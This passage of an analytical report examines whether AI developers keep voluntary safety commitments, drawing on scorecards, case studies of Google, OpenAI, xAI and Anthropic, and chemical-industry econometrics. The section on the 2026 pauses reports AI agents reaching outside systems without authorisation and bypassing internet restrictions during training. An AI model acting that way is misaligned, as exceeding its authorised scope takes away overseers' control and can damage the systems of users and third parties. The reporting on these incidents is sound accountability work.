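| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 88% |

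A small part of the overall gap comes from the scoring. Forum membership was enough to earn two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Leaving out both indicators changes the averages to 72.6% and 42.1% and shrinks the gap from 34 percentage points to about 31. Leaving out the commitment on marking content, which included points awarded automatically, widens the gap to 37.

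Alternatively, the leaders may simply employ more people to write things up. This probably helps them against start-ups such as Stability AI, but Apple, Nvidia and IBM could afford to publish anything they liked. The leaders' advantage is also smaller in public reporting, where writing matters most, than in red-teaming or bug bounties.

The commitments also suit some businesses better than others. When the first seven companies signed in July 2023, the text covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and it named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples. All five are products of companies in that first group, and a standard built around the leaders' products will tend to make the leaders look compliant. For the eight companies that signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best but kept the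 promises essentially the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that some of these promises made little sense for some signatories. For example, one company that largely doesn't develop models promised to guard model weights.

Some of the rewarded practices are also older than the promises. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the company signed. Adobe founded its Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, and the initiative helped it earn a point for working with others on marking content. Wang and colleagues' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, months before any of them signed.

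The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' finding that early signatories score higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, and they suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The finding also adds little to the one about the Forum, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, a start-up that scored 37%.

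This leaves the possibility that the leaders tried harder. The best evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models. No other signatory earned the point for sharing information with the government. The institute did not exist when the two companies signed, so at least this practice was new. But they may have agreed for other reasons, such as to influence future rules or get help with tests they would otherwise have run alone.

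Most of the gap is probably explained by how well the text fits the leading firms' business and by practices they already had, though extra effort may explain some of it. The scorecard gives no reason to think that these firms neglect their promises more than other signatories do, at least in what they publish. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about dominant firms, but it fits fairly well with the subtler worry that such firms obtain promises they can easily keep.

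### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 seem to allow a simpler test, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025 the list included ten of the sixteen original signatories, so those ten had published something around the deadline. The only other company listed was Magic, a start-up that had joined the commitments later.

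Even this count depends on what qualifies as a framework. It drops to nine without xAI's document, which was labelled a draft, and would rise to twelve with the "similar documents" that METR (2025) noted IBM and Samsung had published. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, required more than a published document and concluded that most of the sixteen had not met every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not.

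Four companies joined after the Seoul summit. The British government, which hosts the official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added organisations to the list as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. A company that joined so late had little time to write a framework before the Paris summit, but it has had plenty of time since then.

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve of the twenty companies had kept the promise, with Nvidia the only addition since March. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which drew on METR's work, reported in June 2026 that eight still had not. Those eight are all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and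 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

All six signatories of the 2026 accord are among the twelve companies that published a framework. Some of the eight that didn't are enormous, so publishing is again more closely related to leadership in AI than to size. IBM and Samsung may have thought that a document about catastrophic risks had little to do with their models. That excuse is harder to accept from Mistral, Europe's leading model developer.

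### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Counting published frameworks does not distinguish good ones from bad ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also tries to judge quality. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey.

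Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They applied absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the domain scores, on a scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
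|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in this category, including those whose leaders talk about this danger most.

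A company that publishes a safety framework can still receive a lower grade than one that doesn't. xAI published a framework, as it promised in Seoul, but the institute found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release. Z.ai made the same promise and has published no framework, so a simple count of kept promises would favor xAI. Z.ai nonetheless finished above xAI overall, partly because the reviewers gave it credit for the Chinese regulations it works under.

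The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's grade by revealing practices that outsiders didn't know about. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The grades don't show how much of that drop came from worse conduct and how much from weaker evidence.

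Two of the 37 indicators deserve some scepticism. One rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and a firm could reasonably refuse to sign it while keeping every promise it had made. The institute reports no fixed weight for either indicator and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the two indicators affect a company's grade.

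Changes between editions are hard to interpret too. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but the institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer had joined the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the new edition as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The wording of the firms' own policies is stronger evidence of erosion, since the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

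### Where the leaders disclose less

The leading developers do less well when the questions concern commercial secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they reveal about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and effects after release. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of the four members of Wang and colleagues' team, also worked on the index, so the contrast between the results is unlikely to be due to hostility between two groups of researchers.

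*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that the average transparency score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, with 95. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished in the middle. IBM had scored lower than all five on the White House scorecard.

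Firms' incentives help explain the difference. The White House text covers red-teaming and bug bounties, which any company with a famous chatbot needs for its own protection. The transparency index also covers where the training data came from and how much computing power the company used. Those details could help competitors, and the data sources could help people who want to sue for copyright infringement. IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most advanced models, and openness may even attract its cautious business customers. The leaders disclose less where disclosure could weaken their advantage, as the models of voluntary standards predict.

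The fall from 58 to 40 is weaker evidence than it appears, because part of the drop comes from a harder test and a different set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which tied for last place with the image generator Midjourney at 14 points. Measuring how much these changes contributed would require scoring the same companies under the old rules.

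Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, among them Anthropic and xAI. A company that writes its own report can point to disclosures that outsiders would miss, so the scores may understate how open those six are. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions separately.

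Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, shared reputation has not been enough to bring the leaders up to IBM's level of transparency.

### What documents leave out

All of these scorecards must largely trust what companies say, so their scores can be too high or too low. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It does not try to assess spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

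These errors may not cancel out when leading firms are compared with the rest. The leaders get more scrutiny from journalists and regulators, so they have more reason to write a good policy whether or not they follow it, which would exaggerate their lead. They also have more to fear from spies and competitors, so they may hide good security work, which would understate their lead. The 34-point gap in documents could correspond to a larger gap in conduct, a smaller one or none.

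The scores also can't show what firms would have done without signing, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. A better design would apply the same 30 questions to documents from before July 2023 and to similar companies that never signed. If signing mattered, signatories should have improved more than the others. The transparency index allows a crude comparison, since xAI and Midjourney share last place and neither signed the 2023 commitments. But companies that dislike disclosure are also less likely to promise it, so that dislike could explain both why these two scored low and why they didn't sign.

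Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did about each part of it and, in particular, what they changed because they had signed. Companies would still write these reports themselves and could easily claim that the commitment led to changes they had already planned. But an employee or a journalist could more easily expose a false statement about a specific change than a general claim to care about safety.

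It has also become harder to tell voluntary compliance from legal compliance. Zhang and colleagues note that since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A framework published in February 2025 is reasonable evidence that a firm kept a voluntary promise, but one that a large developer publishes today may show only that it obeys the law.

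## Case reports of broken, rewritten and costly AI promises

Case reports follow a single promise from its wording to what the firm did and how it explained itself. They can show that a firm published a safety report three weeks after it released the model, which a scorecard compiled on one date can't. Some episodes turn out to be breaches, and others are disputes over wording. A firm may also rewrite its promise or keep it at real cost to its business, and the last of these is the hardest to establish.

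### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report on 25 March 2025. It said the model beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Ten months earlier, in the Seoul commitments that the UK government published, Google had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations. It had also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing those risks.

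On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow at the full launch. Days earlier, as TIME pointed out, Google had opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. Google then told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

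On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google also told TIME that the outside testers were three private groups and the British government's AI Security Institute, which had received the model only after its release.

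The Seoul text sets no deadline for a safety report and does not define deployment, so Google can dispute that its report was 22 days late. Its decision to give the British institute access only after release looks bad, but under the text firms should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the government it mainly refers to is the firm's own, which for Google is that of the United States. Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks. Earlier, at the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but by April 2024 three of them had not given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

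Google has a weaker defence on the promise to explain the role of governments. The Seoul text lets firms withhold some commercially sensitive information about how they carry out their commitments, but it makes no such exception for this promise. Google didn't answer when journalists asked whether it had shared the model with governments, and it took five months to answer. That was a breach, which Google later remedied. The dispute over the late report is still about wording. The parliamentarians seem to have understood this, since they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable.

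### OpenAI and the meaning of "frontier"

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. According to Nolan, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning systems, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

This argument is reasonable under the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". GPT-4.1 arguably didn't. The 2023 White House commitments are less helpful to OpenAI, because they used GPT-4 as a benchmark for the models they covered, and GPT-4.1 was an improvement on it. So OpenAI owed a report if the threshold stayed at the July 2023 frontier, but not if it rose with each new model.

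This is another dispute over wording, and OpenAI probably has the stronger argument. But under its reading, a developer would owe the public a report only on its best model, even if far more people used a cheaper one.

OpenAI had less of an excuse in February 2025, when it published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. TIME noted that OpenAI was publishing same-day reports again by the time it released GPT-5 that August. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a prompt report is now weak evidence that a developer keeps its voluntary promises.

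Vague wording had protected firms before. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the companies' bug bounties. OpenAI's excluded problems with the models themselves, and Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman nonetheless thought that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

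He had a stronger complaint about Microsoft and Meta, which didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. The White House text specifically mentioned this ability, which left the firms less room to argue. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which it considered a possible precursor to self-copying.

### A missed date and a missing share of computing power

xAI's failure to meet its own deadline leaves little room for argument. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that it had missed the date, which The Midas Project had noticed. xAI's official channels offered no explanation.

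xAI (2025) later published a framework dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. It lists thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so the company could ignore all of them without breaking its word. By missing the deadline, xAI clearly broke a commitment it had made voluntarily.

The next version, which xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December 2025, includes a statement that it complies with California's new law, which took effect two days later. xAI met this deadline, which carried penalties, after missing its own by more than three months. The economic models would predict this difference, but two dates at one firm can't establish that the penalties caused it.

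OpenAI's best-known broken promise is harder to prove. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI had turned down its requests for more computing power.

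If those sources were right, OpenAI was breaking the promise in substance. It could reply that the four years run until July 2027, or that safety research elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. Only OpenAI has the figures, so this is best described as a probable breach, whereas anyone could check xAI's breach from the dates alone.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic changed its promise before any clear breach. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025, the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". If a model reached a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training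 any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

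| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | No general duty to pause; delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all rivals at that level have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
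| A rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | The most demanding safeguards are already only recommendations |
| A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Write a case showing that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No such threshold; the next one is a model that could double the pace of AI progress |
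| Reporting | Summaries of safety findings when a model is deployed | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the models were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, since a RAND report describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

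The policy also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's race model describes much the same problem.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI argue that the old pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a report admitting the risk while justifying the release won't cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They think Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models. And if only collective action can solve the problem, they say, the company should be lobbying harder for regulation.

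Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they doubted that it would ever have paused. They thought an honest account of what it would do was better than a pledge it would abandon under pressure. This is reasonable if the pledge was empty, but Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters for blocking help with weapons, which suggests that the pledge wasn't entirely empty.

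Part of the dispute is about how much the old pledge promised. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 the company widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The wider exception was in place for 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pledge. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

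Anthropic had also made smaller changes at convenient moments. Its ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect weights from most thieves, but not from the most capable states. In May 2025, the month it first activated the standard, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 10 February 2026, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It dropped the threshold two weeks later.

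The timing was probably not as bad as it looks. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case and security that Anthropic already had, so the company was not facing a pause, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Still, Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it, which is when a threshold is most useful.

### Why rewriting is not breaking

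A company can change its own safety framework alone, whereas changing a contract normally requires the other party's consent. Under both versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, but doesn't need the trust's consent. Customers, governments and the public have no vote.

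A firm breaks such a policy only if it acts against the text in force at the time. Suppose Anthropic had known in February 2026 that a new model needed stronger security than it could provide. Continuing to train that model on 23 February would have been a breach, unless Anthropic had first used the exception about rivals. Two days later, under the revised policy, the same training would probably have been allowed. Anthropic published the new text on the day it took effect, so outsiders could not object to it while the old promise still applied.

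The Seoul commitments appear firmer because no single firm can edit them. They include a promise not to develop a model whose risks a firm can't keep below its thresholds. But the text also allows signatories' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length. The natural reading is that a firm may change how it keeps the promise but may not drop it. A lawyer for Anthropic would argue that the promise itself can change, because the clause covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" and the promise is in paragraph IV. So Anthropic rewrote its own policy, but whether it broke the Seoul promise depends on how the clause is read.

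Rewriting a promise can do more lasting damage than breaking it. Critics can keep quoting a broken promise until the firm returns to it, but once the firm has weakened the text, it can comply fully with the new version. A firm that rewrites openly does at least tell the public what to expect, whereas people go on relying on a promise that has been broken in secret.

A leading firm's changes also affect its rivals. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and many of them used its policy as a model. If those companies now weaken their own frameworks, the industry's standard will fall without any company breaching its framework. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause, which suggests that this has begun but doesn't show that the others were following Anthropic.

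### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their models reached outside systems without authorisation. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

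OpenAI stopped more of its work in September after an agent, a model that acts through software tools, got around a restriction on its internet access during training. The company ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

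Anthropic's own policy is a poor explanation for its pause in August, since the company had dropped its general duty to pause six months earlier. The remaining conditions concerned its lead and its rivals' safeguards, not incidents in testing. In April it had also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it used that freedom in August. Its Seoul promise may still have played a part, but that promise applies when safeguards cannot keep a risk below the firm's threshold, which is a higher bar than a failure in testing.

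OpenAI's framework explains a little more. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, had reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. The framework at least gave OpenAI a category for the danger and a reason to act before release. But by the September pause, OpenAI had already classified Astra at that level and begun releasing it, and the immediate cause of that pause was a new incident.

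The two firms had made different promises, yet each stopped work soon after its own models went outside their permitted bounds, which suggests that the incidents were the main cause. Shared outside pressures, most obviously the prospect of regulation, could also have contributed. State laws and an investigation by the trade regulator may have worried the firms more than federal legislation, since the federal government showed little sign of imposing a strict law. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* describes investors celebrating the administration's refusal to regulate.

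The firms also had investors to consider. Both chief executives called in September for a slower pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reports that some critics saw this as an attempt to win over investors before the companies' stock-market listings, and to prepare for midterm elections in which voters might turn against the industry. The critics meant the executives' statements, not the pauses, but a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid another incident, whether or not it has promised anything.

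OpenAI's shelved release comes closest to contradicting the prediction that firms will seldom delay an important product. The company gave up an autumn release while its rivals continued with theirs. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Even a few weeks' delay matters when rivals release models that often.

Yet OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions inside their systems, and they might sue over the damage. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A better test of its promises would be a model that customers wanted and could use safely, but that endangered people with no connection to OpenAI. Shelving the model was cautious, costly and consistent with what OpenAI had promised, but the evidence that the promise caused the decision is weak.

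### What case reports can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove a breach. xAI missed a date it had set, and an industry average score wouldn't change that. A case can also show how a promise failed. The Gemini episode showed that the promise lacked a deadline and left a word undefined, both of which a later text could easily fix.

Cases can't show how often firms break their promises. That would require a list of every promise that came due, including the ones firms kept without attracting attention, such as publishing a model card on time.

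Critics' choice of targets also skews the record of broken promises. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI in Britain, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). By then xAI had gone weeks without publishing any safety report for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". xAI's safety reporting was worse than Google's, but the British parliamentarians wrote to Google.

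A firm that publishes its failures can appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't list them or keeps the list private. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its failures to follow its own policy. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders would probably not have discovered either fault. Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so the same delay would no longer have been a breach.

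Comparing firms by the number of known breaches is unfair, and it gives a careful firm a reason to disclose less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm breaks five promises and discloses four of the breaches, while another breaks twenty and outsiders discover two. The first firm would look twice as bad, although the second broke four times as many promises.

The cases that reach the public also tend to involve failures that outsiders can see, such as a missing document or a missed date. Reports about who can access the model weights, or how much computing power a safety team receives, usually depend on people inside the firm. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, the researchers'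 colleagues may now be slower to speak up, and if fewer breaches come to light as a result, OpenAI's record will seem to improve.

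## Statistical comparisons from other industries

Some voluntary programmes in older industries attracted hundreds of firms, while many similar firms stayed out. Comparing the two groups helps estimate what a member would have done if it had promised nothing, which a case report can't show. Economists have studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, in particular detail. For more than a decade it required no outside audits, and its members faced little risk of expulsion.

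### Why a plain comparison misleads

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs Responsible Care, reports a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The programme may have caused this reduction, but non-members may have cut theirs by just as much.

Comparing members with non-members in a single year is also unreliable, because firms choose whether to join, a problem economists call self-selection. The programme can look effective if firms with clean, modern plants join because they already meet the standard, or harmful if firms with bad records join to improve their reputations.

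Researchers can partly solve the problem by comparing changes over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average plant emits the following tonnages.

| | Before the programme | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Non-members | 100 | 75 | −25 |

After the programme starts, members still pollute twice as much as non-members, just as they did before. Members cut their emissions by 50 tonnes, and non-members, who had promised nothing, cut theirs by 25. A researcher would subtract the second change from the first and credit the programme with the remaining 25 tonnes. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effects of any lasting difference between the groups, such as members' larger plants, and of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new law.

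The method still depends on a guess about what members would have done without the programme. Subtracting tonnages assumes that they would have cut 25 tonnes, as non-members did. But both groups cut their emissions by the same proportion, a quarter, and if members would have made that proportional cut anyway, the programme had no effect.

The method can also fail if firms join just as they are about to change anyway, perhaps because they have already ordered cleaner equipment. A programme may also affect firms that never join, for example by drawing campaigners' attention to them. Comparing members with non-members then no longer shows what would have happened without the programme.

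### Who joined Responsible Care

The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), an influential study of the programme, notes that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. According to the industry's own polls, only people who lived near a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. So the firms had a strong reason to protect their shared reputation.

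Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, though one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme had six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but set no limits on pollution. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each firm's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year and sent it to the association.

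King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database where plants must report their emissions if they handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then estimated what a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its reported emissions.

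About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. Members tended to be larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known than non-members. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which companies and brands they recognised. The theory of shared reputation predicts that such firms will join, because they lose most when the whole industry gets a bad name.

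Members also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than expected for their size and branch. This looks like adverse selection, though King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. Firms that joined later were also dirtier than average, but there was no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

### What happened to members' emissions

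From 1990 to 1996, members' emissions improved more slowly than non-members', relative to what was normal for their size and branch. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation between firms from year to year, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record. That stricter test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

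King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of reducing total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The gap was smaller when King and Lenox analysed plants instead of whole firms. Members' rate then rose by about 6 points and non-members' by 13.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have affected non-members more than members, by directing outside pressure at them. If so, their comparison understates the programme's benefit, because the programme also improved the non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade.

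Large firms cut their total emissions faster than small ones, which King and Lenox attribute to economies of scale in pollution control. Well-known firms were more likely to sign, but they did not improve significantly faster than lesser-known ones.

The main weakness of the study is that its models explain only a few per cent of the variation in firms' improvement. It also relies on doubtful figures for plant size, some of which King and Lenox estimated from the changes in production that plants reported. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, warns that a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of its new output to its old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

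Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and dealt with self-selection more directly. They looked for instruments, which are influences that would push a firm to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being examined. For example, if Dow Chemical comes under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes more attractive to the whole company, but the pressure shouldn't directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. This reasoning fails if Dow also uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that there were no such spillovers.

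Membership in the programme was estimated to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. The average plant was reducing its pollution by about 4% a year, so joining set a plant back roughly four years.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found an effect that wasn't distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Neither version suggests that membership brought a worthwhile reduction, but the claim that it did harm depends on the choice of data and method. The working paper also found no significant difference in the programme's effect between large and small firms, which gives little support to the idea that leading firms keep shared commitments better than others.

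King and Lenox argue that a programme can act as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless members look alike so that outsiders put less pressure on the careless ones. This could explain how joining makes a firm pollute more. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry than before it, but that this harm fell once the programme existed.

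That was good for the industry, but it may have weakened firms' reason to keep the promise. If a programme reduces the industry-wide loss from a scandal without changing conduct, firms have less to lose by cheating.

### Why accidents may have fallen

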